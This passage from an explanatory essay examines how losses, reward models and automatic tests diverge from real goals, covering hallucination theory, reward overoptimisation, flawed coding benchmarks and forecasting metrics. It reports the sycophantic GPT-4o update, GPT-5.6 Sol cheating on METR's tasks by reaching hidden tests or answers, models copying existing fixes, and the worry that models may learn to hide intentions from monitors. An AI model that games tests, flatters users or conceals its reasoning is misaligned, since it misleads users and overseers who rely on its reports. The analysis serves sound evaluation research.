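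In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to response length, while coverage stayed the same. Within a training run, KL kept improving but coverage sometimes got worse. The two predicted success about equally well when the model had few attempts, but coverage was the better predictor when it had many.

Outside such experiments, nobody knows the true probability p, so developers cannot calculate coverage exactly. Chen, Huang and colleagues propose comparing saved versions of a model with one another. The developer compares each version with every other, counting the example responses to which the other version gives at least N times as much probability, and selects the version whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, this method selected better versions for repeated sampling than choosing the version with the lowest KL did.

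Good coverage of the training text is useful only if the text contains good answers. If one in ten of the text's responses is correct and the model fails to cover 1% of all responses, it could miss a tenth of the correct ones. The link between coverage and success is also less certain for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N, because the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are unknown.

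### Longer fine-tuning and repeated attempts

Training longer on cross-entropy can also reduce the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to answer 12,000 mathematics problems without any reasoning, then tested it on 500 others. The table shows how often at least one attempt was correct.

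| Passes through the training data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Success at the first attempt rose by more than half, while success over 256 attempts fell by almost a third. The model had become overconfident, putting more and more probability on its most probable answer. That answer was usually wrong, so further attempts mostly repeated the same mistake.

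Chen, Raventós and colleagues treat minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising success at the first attempt. The two are not quite equivalent, since a model that gives the correct answer probability 1 on half the problems and 0 on the rest succeeds half the time but has infinite cross-entropy. The damage more likely comes from memorising the training problems. Repeated passes push the probability of each known answer towards 100%, and this confidence carries over to new problems, where it is less justified.

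Their remedy is a loss that matches the way people will use the model:

−ln(1 − (1 − p)^N)

where p is the probability of the correct answer. This is the log loss for getting it right at least once in N attempts, and with N = 1 it is ordinary log loss. With N = 256, an answer that already has a probability of 0.1% contributes 88% of its usual gradient. At 1% the share falls to 21%, and at 5% it is close to zero, so training moves on to the problems that the model still cannot solve. Models trained with N near the number of attempts in the test did best, and no single N was best throughout.

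The effect was much milder when the model learned to write out its reasoning, as many current models do. Over 64 attempts, the success rate under ordinary log loss rose from 51.2% after one training pass to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five. An approximate version of the new loss reached 64.3% after five passes, but it succeeded less often on the first attempt (7.8% against 9.9%). Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise a correct answer, for instance with a proof checker.

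### False statements from true text

Errors in the training text explain only some of language models' false statements. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

If every statement in the training text were true, a model that matched the text's distribution perfectly would never state a falsehood, so in this respect the loss is not misspecified. But a perfect match would take a prohibitive amount of data, and log loss affects how the model handles facts it has not seen.

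For example, suppose an obituary is about to give the birthday of someone the model has never encountered. The model can predict that a date comes next, but not which one. Its expected loss is lowest, at ln 365 or about 5.9, when it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Any date it then writes has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. If it instead put 90% of the probability on "I don't know" and spread the rest evenly over the dates, its loss would rise to about 8.2, because the text that follows is a date.

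Kalai and colleagues make the argument general by showing that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They turn the language model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. They prove that

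generation error ≥ 2 · classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. Training on log loss pushes δ towards zero, since otherwise rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss. When facts follow no pattern and are absent from the training data, the classifier does little better than a coin toss, so almost everything the model says about them is wrong.

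The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many other facts are missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The exact theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln n)/√n from this minimum for n training examples, which is 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

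Kalai and colleagues dispute others' claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that this is true only of base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it would have a poor log loss on ordinary text. They also note that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning.

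The theory is limited in what it counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) observes that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, which the new result extends, a "fact" is any statement that the document distribution can produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement were true. The newer version explicitly separates valid statements from errors, but assumes that the training text contains only valid ones.

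### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give it only partial credit.

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Suppose two models know the answers to 70% of the questions. One abstains on the rest and scores 70%. The other guesses on the rest, gets a fifth of those guesses right and scores 76%, although 24% of its answers are false. A developer who chooses models by this score will pick the one that guesses.

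Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing benchmarks. A wrong answer then costs t/(1 − t) points and abstaining still earns 0, so the expected score of answering is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if q is above t. (They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right, q | Right-or-wrong grading | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
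|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 1, the model that abstains still scores 70%, while the one that guesses falls to 52%. Stating the target in the question lets a model adjust to it, as a doctor does when the harm from a missed diagnosis changes. If the target is hidden, the penalty determines whether a model that tends to abstain scores higher than one that tends to guess.

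Kalai and colleagues accept that letting models search for facts reduces hallucinations, but point out that right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search finds nothing. Search may do little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word. Kalai and colleagues concede that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out other ways of expressing doubt, such as hedging or asking a question.

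The arithmetic case against current grading is strong, but the effect of that grading on real models is harder to judge. A benchmark affects a model only if developers train on similar scores or use the results to decide which version to release. Kalai and colleagues argue from these incentives, but they do not report training a model under the new grading to see whether it makes fewer false statements.

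## Learned rewards and automatic tests as training scores

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on scores for its own answers. If a request has a checkable result, such as a bug fix, an automatic test can supply the score. Most requests have no such test, so developers train another model to predict which answers people will prefer and use its predictions as scores. Both kinds of score are proxies for useful, correct work, and training raises them whether or not the work improves.

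### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes the base model on good example answers.
2. The resulting model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one in each pair.
3. A reward model learns to give every answer a score, r, that predicts those choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

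For step 3, most developers assume that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

When a reward model scores two answers equally, it predicts that each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The model's loss is log loss, which is −ln of the probability it gave to the choice people actually made. The model with the lowest loss therefore reproduces people's choices, including their biases. If people pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, that model scores the longer one 0.41 higher. This difference correctly predicts people's choices, but using the scores for training rewards padding.

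Step 4 usually maximises the average of r minus a penalty, λ · KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting model and λ sets the penalty's strength.

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, optimises against the same scores without changing the language model. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

### The gold-reward experiment

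To measure the effects of this optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of the answers at every stage, and asking people each time is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a gold reward, a stronger scorer that stands in for the true goal and that nobody trains against. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used these labels to train and check proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

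The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's own score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold curves well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's reward set to zero, they are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The values of α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it.

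The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum reward, but by the formula it is the value of d at the peak.) The table shows an example with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers per prompt, n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
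| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing the best of ten answers already gives most of the possible gain, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives a smaller gain than that. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the result at n = 60,000. They did not test their reinforcement learning formula on data collected afterwards. That formula also can't hold near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

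One sample question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top choice was a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, its top choice was about potholes, and the gold model rated it slightly above the sponge. Single questions are noisy, but the example also shows that the gold model's scores are an imperfect measure of answers to riddles.

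If the proxy's errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold reward would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the comparison data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so well past the point where it helps.

### What moved the peak

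Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size. Training on more comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies did little better than guessing. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a log loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.693 for giving each answer a 50% chance. Four passes through the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

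A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

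At any given KL divergence, runs with the KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without it, but their gold rewards were no better. The penalty just made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, which can still help a developer who knows where to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

### Training directly on preferences

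Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It uses the same log loss as a reward model but replaces the score r with

λ · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the language model gives to answer y and π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this training. Raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones lowers the loss. A small λ allows the model to move further from its starting point.

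In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training without a reward model prevents overoptimisation. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of λ. Their gold reward was the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

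Performance again rose and then fell. With a loose constraint, the models peaked after seeing about a quarter of the data. Models trained with IPO, which replaces log loss with a squared penalty around a fixed margin, declined less, and the largest showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not remove the rise and fall, so the models must have exploited more than length.

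Neither a model's training loss nor its accuracy at ranking the comparison pairs predicted its win rate well. This may be partly because very different models can reach the same lowest loss. Suppose the data contain two answers to a question, and one person prefers the first while another prefers the second. If the starting model gave the two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. It could give each 50%, or give each 1% and put the other 98% on a third answer that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues confirmed in a small artificial task that all three methods move probability to answers that are not in the data.

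### How much more data helps

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, C, as well as on the KL budget, K. Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 ln N) when N is large. C comparisons give information about at most 2C answers, and only some share p of these is relevant to a new prompt. The optimised policy can therefore gain no more than the best of about 2pC draws. A separate argument limits the gain to σ√(2K) for a KL budget of K. Together these give

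gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pC)})

The researchers also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this limit.

A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √(ln C) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √C and 57.1% for C.

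That rules out fast growth but barely distinguishes the predicted form from ln C, which explained 99.0%. The two larger proxies favoured √(ln C) by a small but statistically significant margin. When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the fit fell to 94.7–96.3%, and ln C did marginally better for the smallest proxy. The 97–99% range in the paper's abstract applies only to labels without noise.

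The returns diminish quickly under either form. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln C) by only 40%. Doubling √(ln C) from there would take 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

The theory also implies that the KL budget should grow by the same amount as ln(pC). With 500 times as many comparisons, a developer could raise the budget by about 6.2. The formula can't be used to calculate the total budget, because p is an idealisation that nobody has measured.

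### Where these accounts differ

In Gao and colleagues' formulas, the gold reward falls without limit as optimisation continues, whereas the bound from Aouad and colleagues levels off. The two are compatible because the bound describes the most that any policy could gain from the data. The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof is the average gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder can't lower the expected gold reward. A neural network fitted to comparisons has no such guarantee. Aouad and colleagues also use only the peak of each curve in their scaling fits, so the fits can't show how steeply the gold reward falls afterwards. The flat bound is therefore not evidence that extra optimisation is harmless.

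The exact shape of the hump is also unsettled. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted their win rates well, but that a parabola in d, which Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n, fitted them about equally well.

They found that larger language models over-optimised less, whereas Gao and colleagues found that language model size had almost no effect. The two results may be compatible, because in direct preference training the language model also serves as the reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more resistant to over-optimisation.

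All three experiments use an AI model as the final judge, so they measure the gap between a proxy and that judge but not any gap between the judge and what people want. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers without training a language model, so their law still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

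In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

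This can happen even when the primary reward has no fault. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If training uses a weighted average of the two, the flattering answer scores higher once user ratings have more than about 36% of the weight.

Before release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

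The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the update had trained the model to get better thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are among the things such trials measure. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved. The testers' doubts were the only warning OpenAI describes that did not come from a metric.

OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. It has not published a comparison of models trained with and without the new reward, so the ratings plausibly played a role, but their effect is unmeasured. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

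### Tests that reject correct work

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses unit tests (small programs that check a piece of code) and mathematical checkers as training scores. Although a program either works or it doesn't, these tests are still proxies, and they can pass incorrect solutions or fail correct ones.

The best-documented errors in automatic tests come from benchmarks, which developers use mainly to judge finished models. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in public software projects, and automatic tests check their fixes. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 and withdrew its support in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected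 correct solutions.

It also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce original, human-written fixes, presumably because the projects' code was in the training data. A test that is too strict may reject other correct solutions but still accepts the original fix, so a model that has memorised the fix will pass where a model that solves the problem afresh may fail. Higher scores among the top-ranked models could therefore reflect better memory of the fixes.

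OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. It withdrew its endorsement, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

When a test of this kind supplies the training score, its effect on training depends on the pattern of its mistakes. If it rejects a tenth of correct programs at random, they all lose the same share of reward on average, so correct programs still score best. But if it requires a particular implementation that the task never mentions, correct programs without that detail always get zero, and the model either learns nothing from the task or learns to guess the unstated requirement.

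### Tests that accept the wrong work

A test can also be too lenient because it checks too little of the task. The news summary site NeuronFeed reports that human reviewers found this fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks and AI reviewers in 4.1%. The disagreement suggests that missing checks are hard to spot. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions from the projects' records instead of solving the tasks.

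The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general weakness. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning, even though the developer may care about the difference.

A few lenient tests can matter more in training than in evaluation. Suppose a model solves 60% of its coding tasks properly, and one task in ten has a test so weak that a superficial change always passes. If the model can't tell which tests are weak, superficial changes pass 10% of the time and proper work 60%, so training favours proper work. If it can tell, superficial changes always pass on the tasks with weak tests, so training favours them on those tasks. A more capable model is more likely to recognise weak tests, so the same tests can become a worse training score as models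 improve.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, showed how much the treatment of such shortcuts can matter. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard software. In some cases it obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

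| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest estimate to the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest to nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

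The estimates vary so much because they depend on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the same ten attempts could place it below, at or above the length of these tasks.

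Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model completes a task within the rules, but may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model can pass by any means. Discarding the attempts could bias the result, because the model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

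METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It believes the model is not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions after that review, but says readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

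### Remedies

Improving the reward model is the remedy with the clearest measured effect. Larger reward models and new comparisons raised the gold reward in every experiment that varied them, though the gains from extra data shrink quickly. Stopping training early also works if the developer has an independent measure of quality to decide when to stop. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty alone did not improve the trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence.

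Another approach is to collect comparisons on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model several times during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds would add βd ln k to the gold reward. At the peak of the reinforcement-learning curve, the reward is βd, so four rounds would more than double it. This prediction seems optimistic, because it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail for large k. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator may instead end up sharing the same blind spots.

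Developers can also combine several reward models, or lower the score where the reward model is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such methods reduced over-optimisation, including one whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. Like the median of several proxies, an ensemble helps little when all its members make the same mistake.

Better instructions may make an AI judge less likely to pass failed attempts. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used records of past attempts with known outcomes to refine a judge's written criteria. On customer-service tasks, the share of failed attempts that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. This is a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as roughly half, and it amounts to a difference of three cases.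 The gain in overall agreement with the true outcomes was not statistically significant. Nobody trained a model against the improved judge, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would last under optimisation.

Auditing and repairing flawed tests is the obvious remedy, but the history of SWE-Bench Pro suggests that a replacement benchmark needs the same scrutiny as the original. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. Both changes address what went wrong, but OpenAI has not reported how well they work.

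Withholding reward when cheating is detected is also sensible, but it makes the detector part of the training score. A model can then raise its score by cheating less or by cheating in ways the detector misses. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models show much less visible misbehaviour, because they may have learned to evade detection.

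## How to detect that a loss and a goal have come apart

Someone has to notice a fault in a loss or reward before anyone can fix it, and the fault will not be visible in the number that training optimises. Developers can look for it in several other ways. The one that takes the fewest resources needs no trained model, while others need extra measurements, dozens of training runs or an independent judge of quality.

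### Work out the best prediction by hand

A formula for the loss and an invented distribution of outcomes were enough to expose the 3 mm rain forecast. The same exercise works on scores whose behaviour is harder to guess. Suppose storms will hit 30% of the points on a map and nothing shows which ones, so a network gives every point the same storm probability, p. The developer is considering four scores:

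- the Brier score, which is squared error;
- the Dice coefficient, in a version that credits the probability given to whatever happened, storm or no storm: 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p);
- the critical success index (CSI), which divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, and so gives no credit for correct "no storm" forecasts: 0.3p / (0.3 + 0.7p);
- the fractions skill score (FSS), which compares the squared error with the largest it could be for two such maps: 0.6p / (p² + 0.3).

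| Storm probability at every point | Brier score (lower is better) | Dice (higher is better) | CSI (higher is better) | FSS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **0.30** | **0.70** | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 55% | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The best forecast is the true 30% under the Brier score, 0% under Dice, 100% under CSI and about 55% under FSS. This version of Dice is 1 minus the mean absolute error, so it rewards forecasting the median, as absolute error did for rain.

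Real networks behaved much as the arithmetic suggests. Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Can we integrate spatial verification methods into neural-network loss functions*, used the same data to train networks with different losses to forecast thunderstorms around Taiwan an hour ahead from satellite images. Networks trained with Dice as the loss typically gave storm probabilities below 5%, while those trained with CSI gave 95% or more over large areas.

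The exercise takes minutes, but it describes only a perfectly trained model, and only for outcomes the developer thought to include.

### Train on many losses and score on many metrics

A developer with the resources to train a model on each candidate loss can score every model on every metric. The resulting grid, like the one for molecular retrieval, shows which losses produce good scores only on their own metrics.

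Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff built the largest such grid described here. They combined nine basic scores with 40 spatial filters, which smooth the maps over a neighbourhood or pick out features of a certain size. Some pairs were unsuitable, which left 336 loss functions, and they trained one network on each. After inspecting the forecasts, they discarded the networks trained on six of the nine scores, including Dice and CSI. They scored the remaining 120 networks on all 336 metrics, which gave 40,320 results.

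For each filter, they ranked the networks on every metric that used it and averaged the ranks. A network trained on some form of FSS had the best average rank for 39 of the 40 filters. For 20 of them, it was trained on FSS with no spatial filter, and for 13 it was trained on a version that kept only wavelengths above 0.1° (about 11 km). The winners would have varied more from filter to filter if the best way to do well at some scale were to train on that scale.

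The choice of metrics may have helped FSS. Networks trained on five of the nine scores produced very high probabilities, and FSS also favours probabilities above the true ones. A panel with many such scores will tend to rank a network highly if it overestimates probabilities. Consistent with this, the network trained on unfiltered FSS had the worst calibration of the six that the researchers examined most closely.

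Which loss did best also depended on the task. In a similar experiment with forecasts two hours ahead, networks trained on neighbourhoods 5 to 13 points across did much better than any trained point by point. Storms are harder to place at two hours, so the double penalty probably matters more. But the network trained on unfiltered FSS failed to converge in that experiment, and the researchers did not retrain it.

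### Measure what the loss ignores

If a loss does not measure some property of the output, training does not push the model to get that property right. Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff discovered this by accident when they filtered both the forecast and the observations inside the loss, so that it compared only features of the chosen size. The networks produced erratic patterns at all other sizes because the loss did not penalise them. Filtering only the observations solved the problem, since any unwanted pattern in the forecast then counted as an error. Some losses that used 25-by-25 neighbourhoods had a milder form of the same fault and produced checkerboard patterns in the forecasts.

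This check needs a list of properties that matter and a way to measure each one, and meteorologists have a long list. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* compares ten AI weather models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's AIFS, on forecasts from 30 dates across all four seasons. Besides the usual error scores, it measures how much variation each model keeps at every scale, how it handles extremes, and whether its winds, temperatures and pressures are physically consistent with each other. One of the four physical tests is geostrophic balance, the approximate balance in large-scale winds between the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation.

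Testing the weather models in several ways revealed errors and changes in ranking that a single score would have hidden. All the models trained on squared error lost energy at small scales. Models also underestimated extremes in tests on two heatwaves, the 2021 Texas freeze, and a winter storm. This bias grew as events moved further beyond normal conditions, and its size differed between hot and cold events. The ranking of the models changed with lead time, and at some lead times two standard accuracy scores ranked them differently.

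The models shared about half of the variance in their errors after one day, and about 60% after five days. A developer therefore learns little about the faults they share by comparing one model with its competitors.

The comparison can't show how much of each fault comes from the loss, because the ten models also differ in design and training. Another obvious cause of the underestimated records is that the training data contain few or no events of that size. The paper is a preprint. Three of its four authors work for RWE Trading Americas, an energy trading company, and the fourth works for Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Energy traders have good reason to want accurate forecasts, but they may care about different properties of a forecast than people who issue storm warnings do.

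### Check whether a gain is only hedging

A model can lower its squared error by making better predictions or by blurring the ones it has. To tell which happened, a developer can blur each competing forecast by the amount that minimises its squared error, then compare the forecasts again.

Suppose a sharp forecast has a correlation of 0.65 with the truth and a blurred one has 0.60, with the true variance set to 1. The formula from the weather section gives an error of 0.70 for the sharp forecast and 0.64 for the blurred one, so the blurred one appears better. With the best amount of blurring, the error is 1 − r². That lowers the sharp forecast's error to 0.58 and leaves the other at 0.64, so the blurred forecast appeared better only because it was hedged.

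GraphCast's developers tested whether its advantage over ECMWF's physics-based forecast came only from blur. They blurred both forecasts optimally at each scale, and GraphCast still had the lower error for most variables and lead times, so blur did not fully explain its advantage. The test needs separate data for choosing the amount of blur. A forecast can also pass it and still be unrealistic, as GraphCast's did by making storms too weak.

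The same idea works for any metric that rewards a simple trick. Evaluators can let every model use the trick and then compare their scores. In the earlier example of right-or-wrong grading, the language model that guessed loses its lead once the other model guesses too.

### Compare loss and metric across runs

A developer who has trained many models can rank them by loss and by the target metric, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. If higher is better on the metric, a correlation of −1 means a lower loss always went with a better score, and +1 means it always went with a worse one.

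In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) did this for models that predict a shopper's next action, such as a search or a purchase. The catalogue has around 100 million items, too many to score at every training step, so training compares the right item with a sample of wrong ones, called negatives. Shoppers see only a ranked list, so one target metric is recall@10, the share of cases where the right item is in the top ten.

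*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding—Generation Trade-off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller problem that the researchers could measure exactly. Their models learned to draw a five-by-five grid of coloured cells from a description and to answer questions about such grids. The researchers trained 63 versions and averaged the accuracy on the two tasks.

| Study | What differed between runs | Rank correlation of loss and metric |
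|---|---|---|
| Brüel Gabrielsson | Model design | about −0.98 |
| Brüel Gabrielsson | Number of negatives, smallest computing budget | +0.93 |
| Brüel Gabrielsson | Number of negatives, budget 1,000 times larger | −1.00 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Training method and data mix, final loss | −0.93 |
| Jiang and colleagues | The same, with loss measured a quarter of the way through | −0.42 |

In one study, the loss tracked ranking quality closely across models, with larger or better-designed models improving on both. But adding negatives at the smallest budget lowered the loss while making the top ten slightly worse. A correlation measured across model designs is therefore weak evidence that a change to the training recipe will improve the ranking if it lowers the loss.

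Brüel Gabrielsson also found that two versions of the loss conflicted. The in-batch loss compares the right item only with other items (negatives) in the same batch of data, while the catalogue loss uses a large part of the catalogue and takes more compute. When the number of negatives varied at the largest budget, the two losses had a correlation of −0.95, so the runs with the best in-batch loss generally had the worst catalogue loss.

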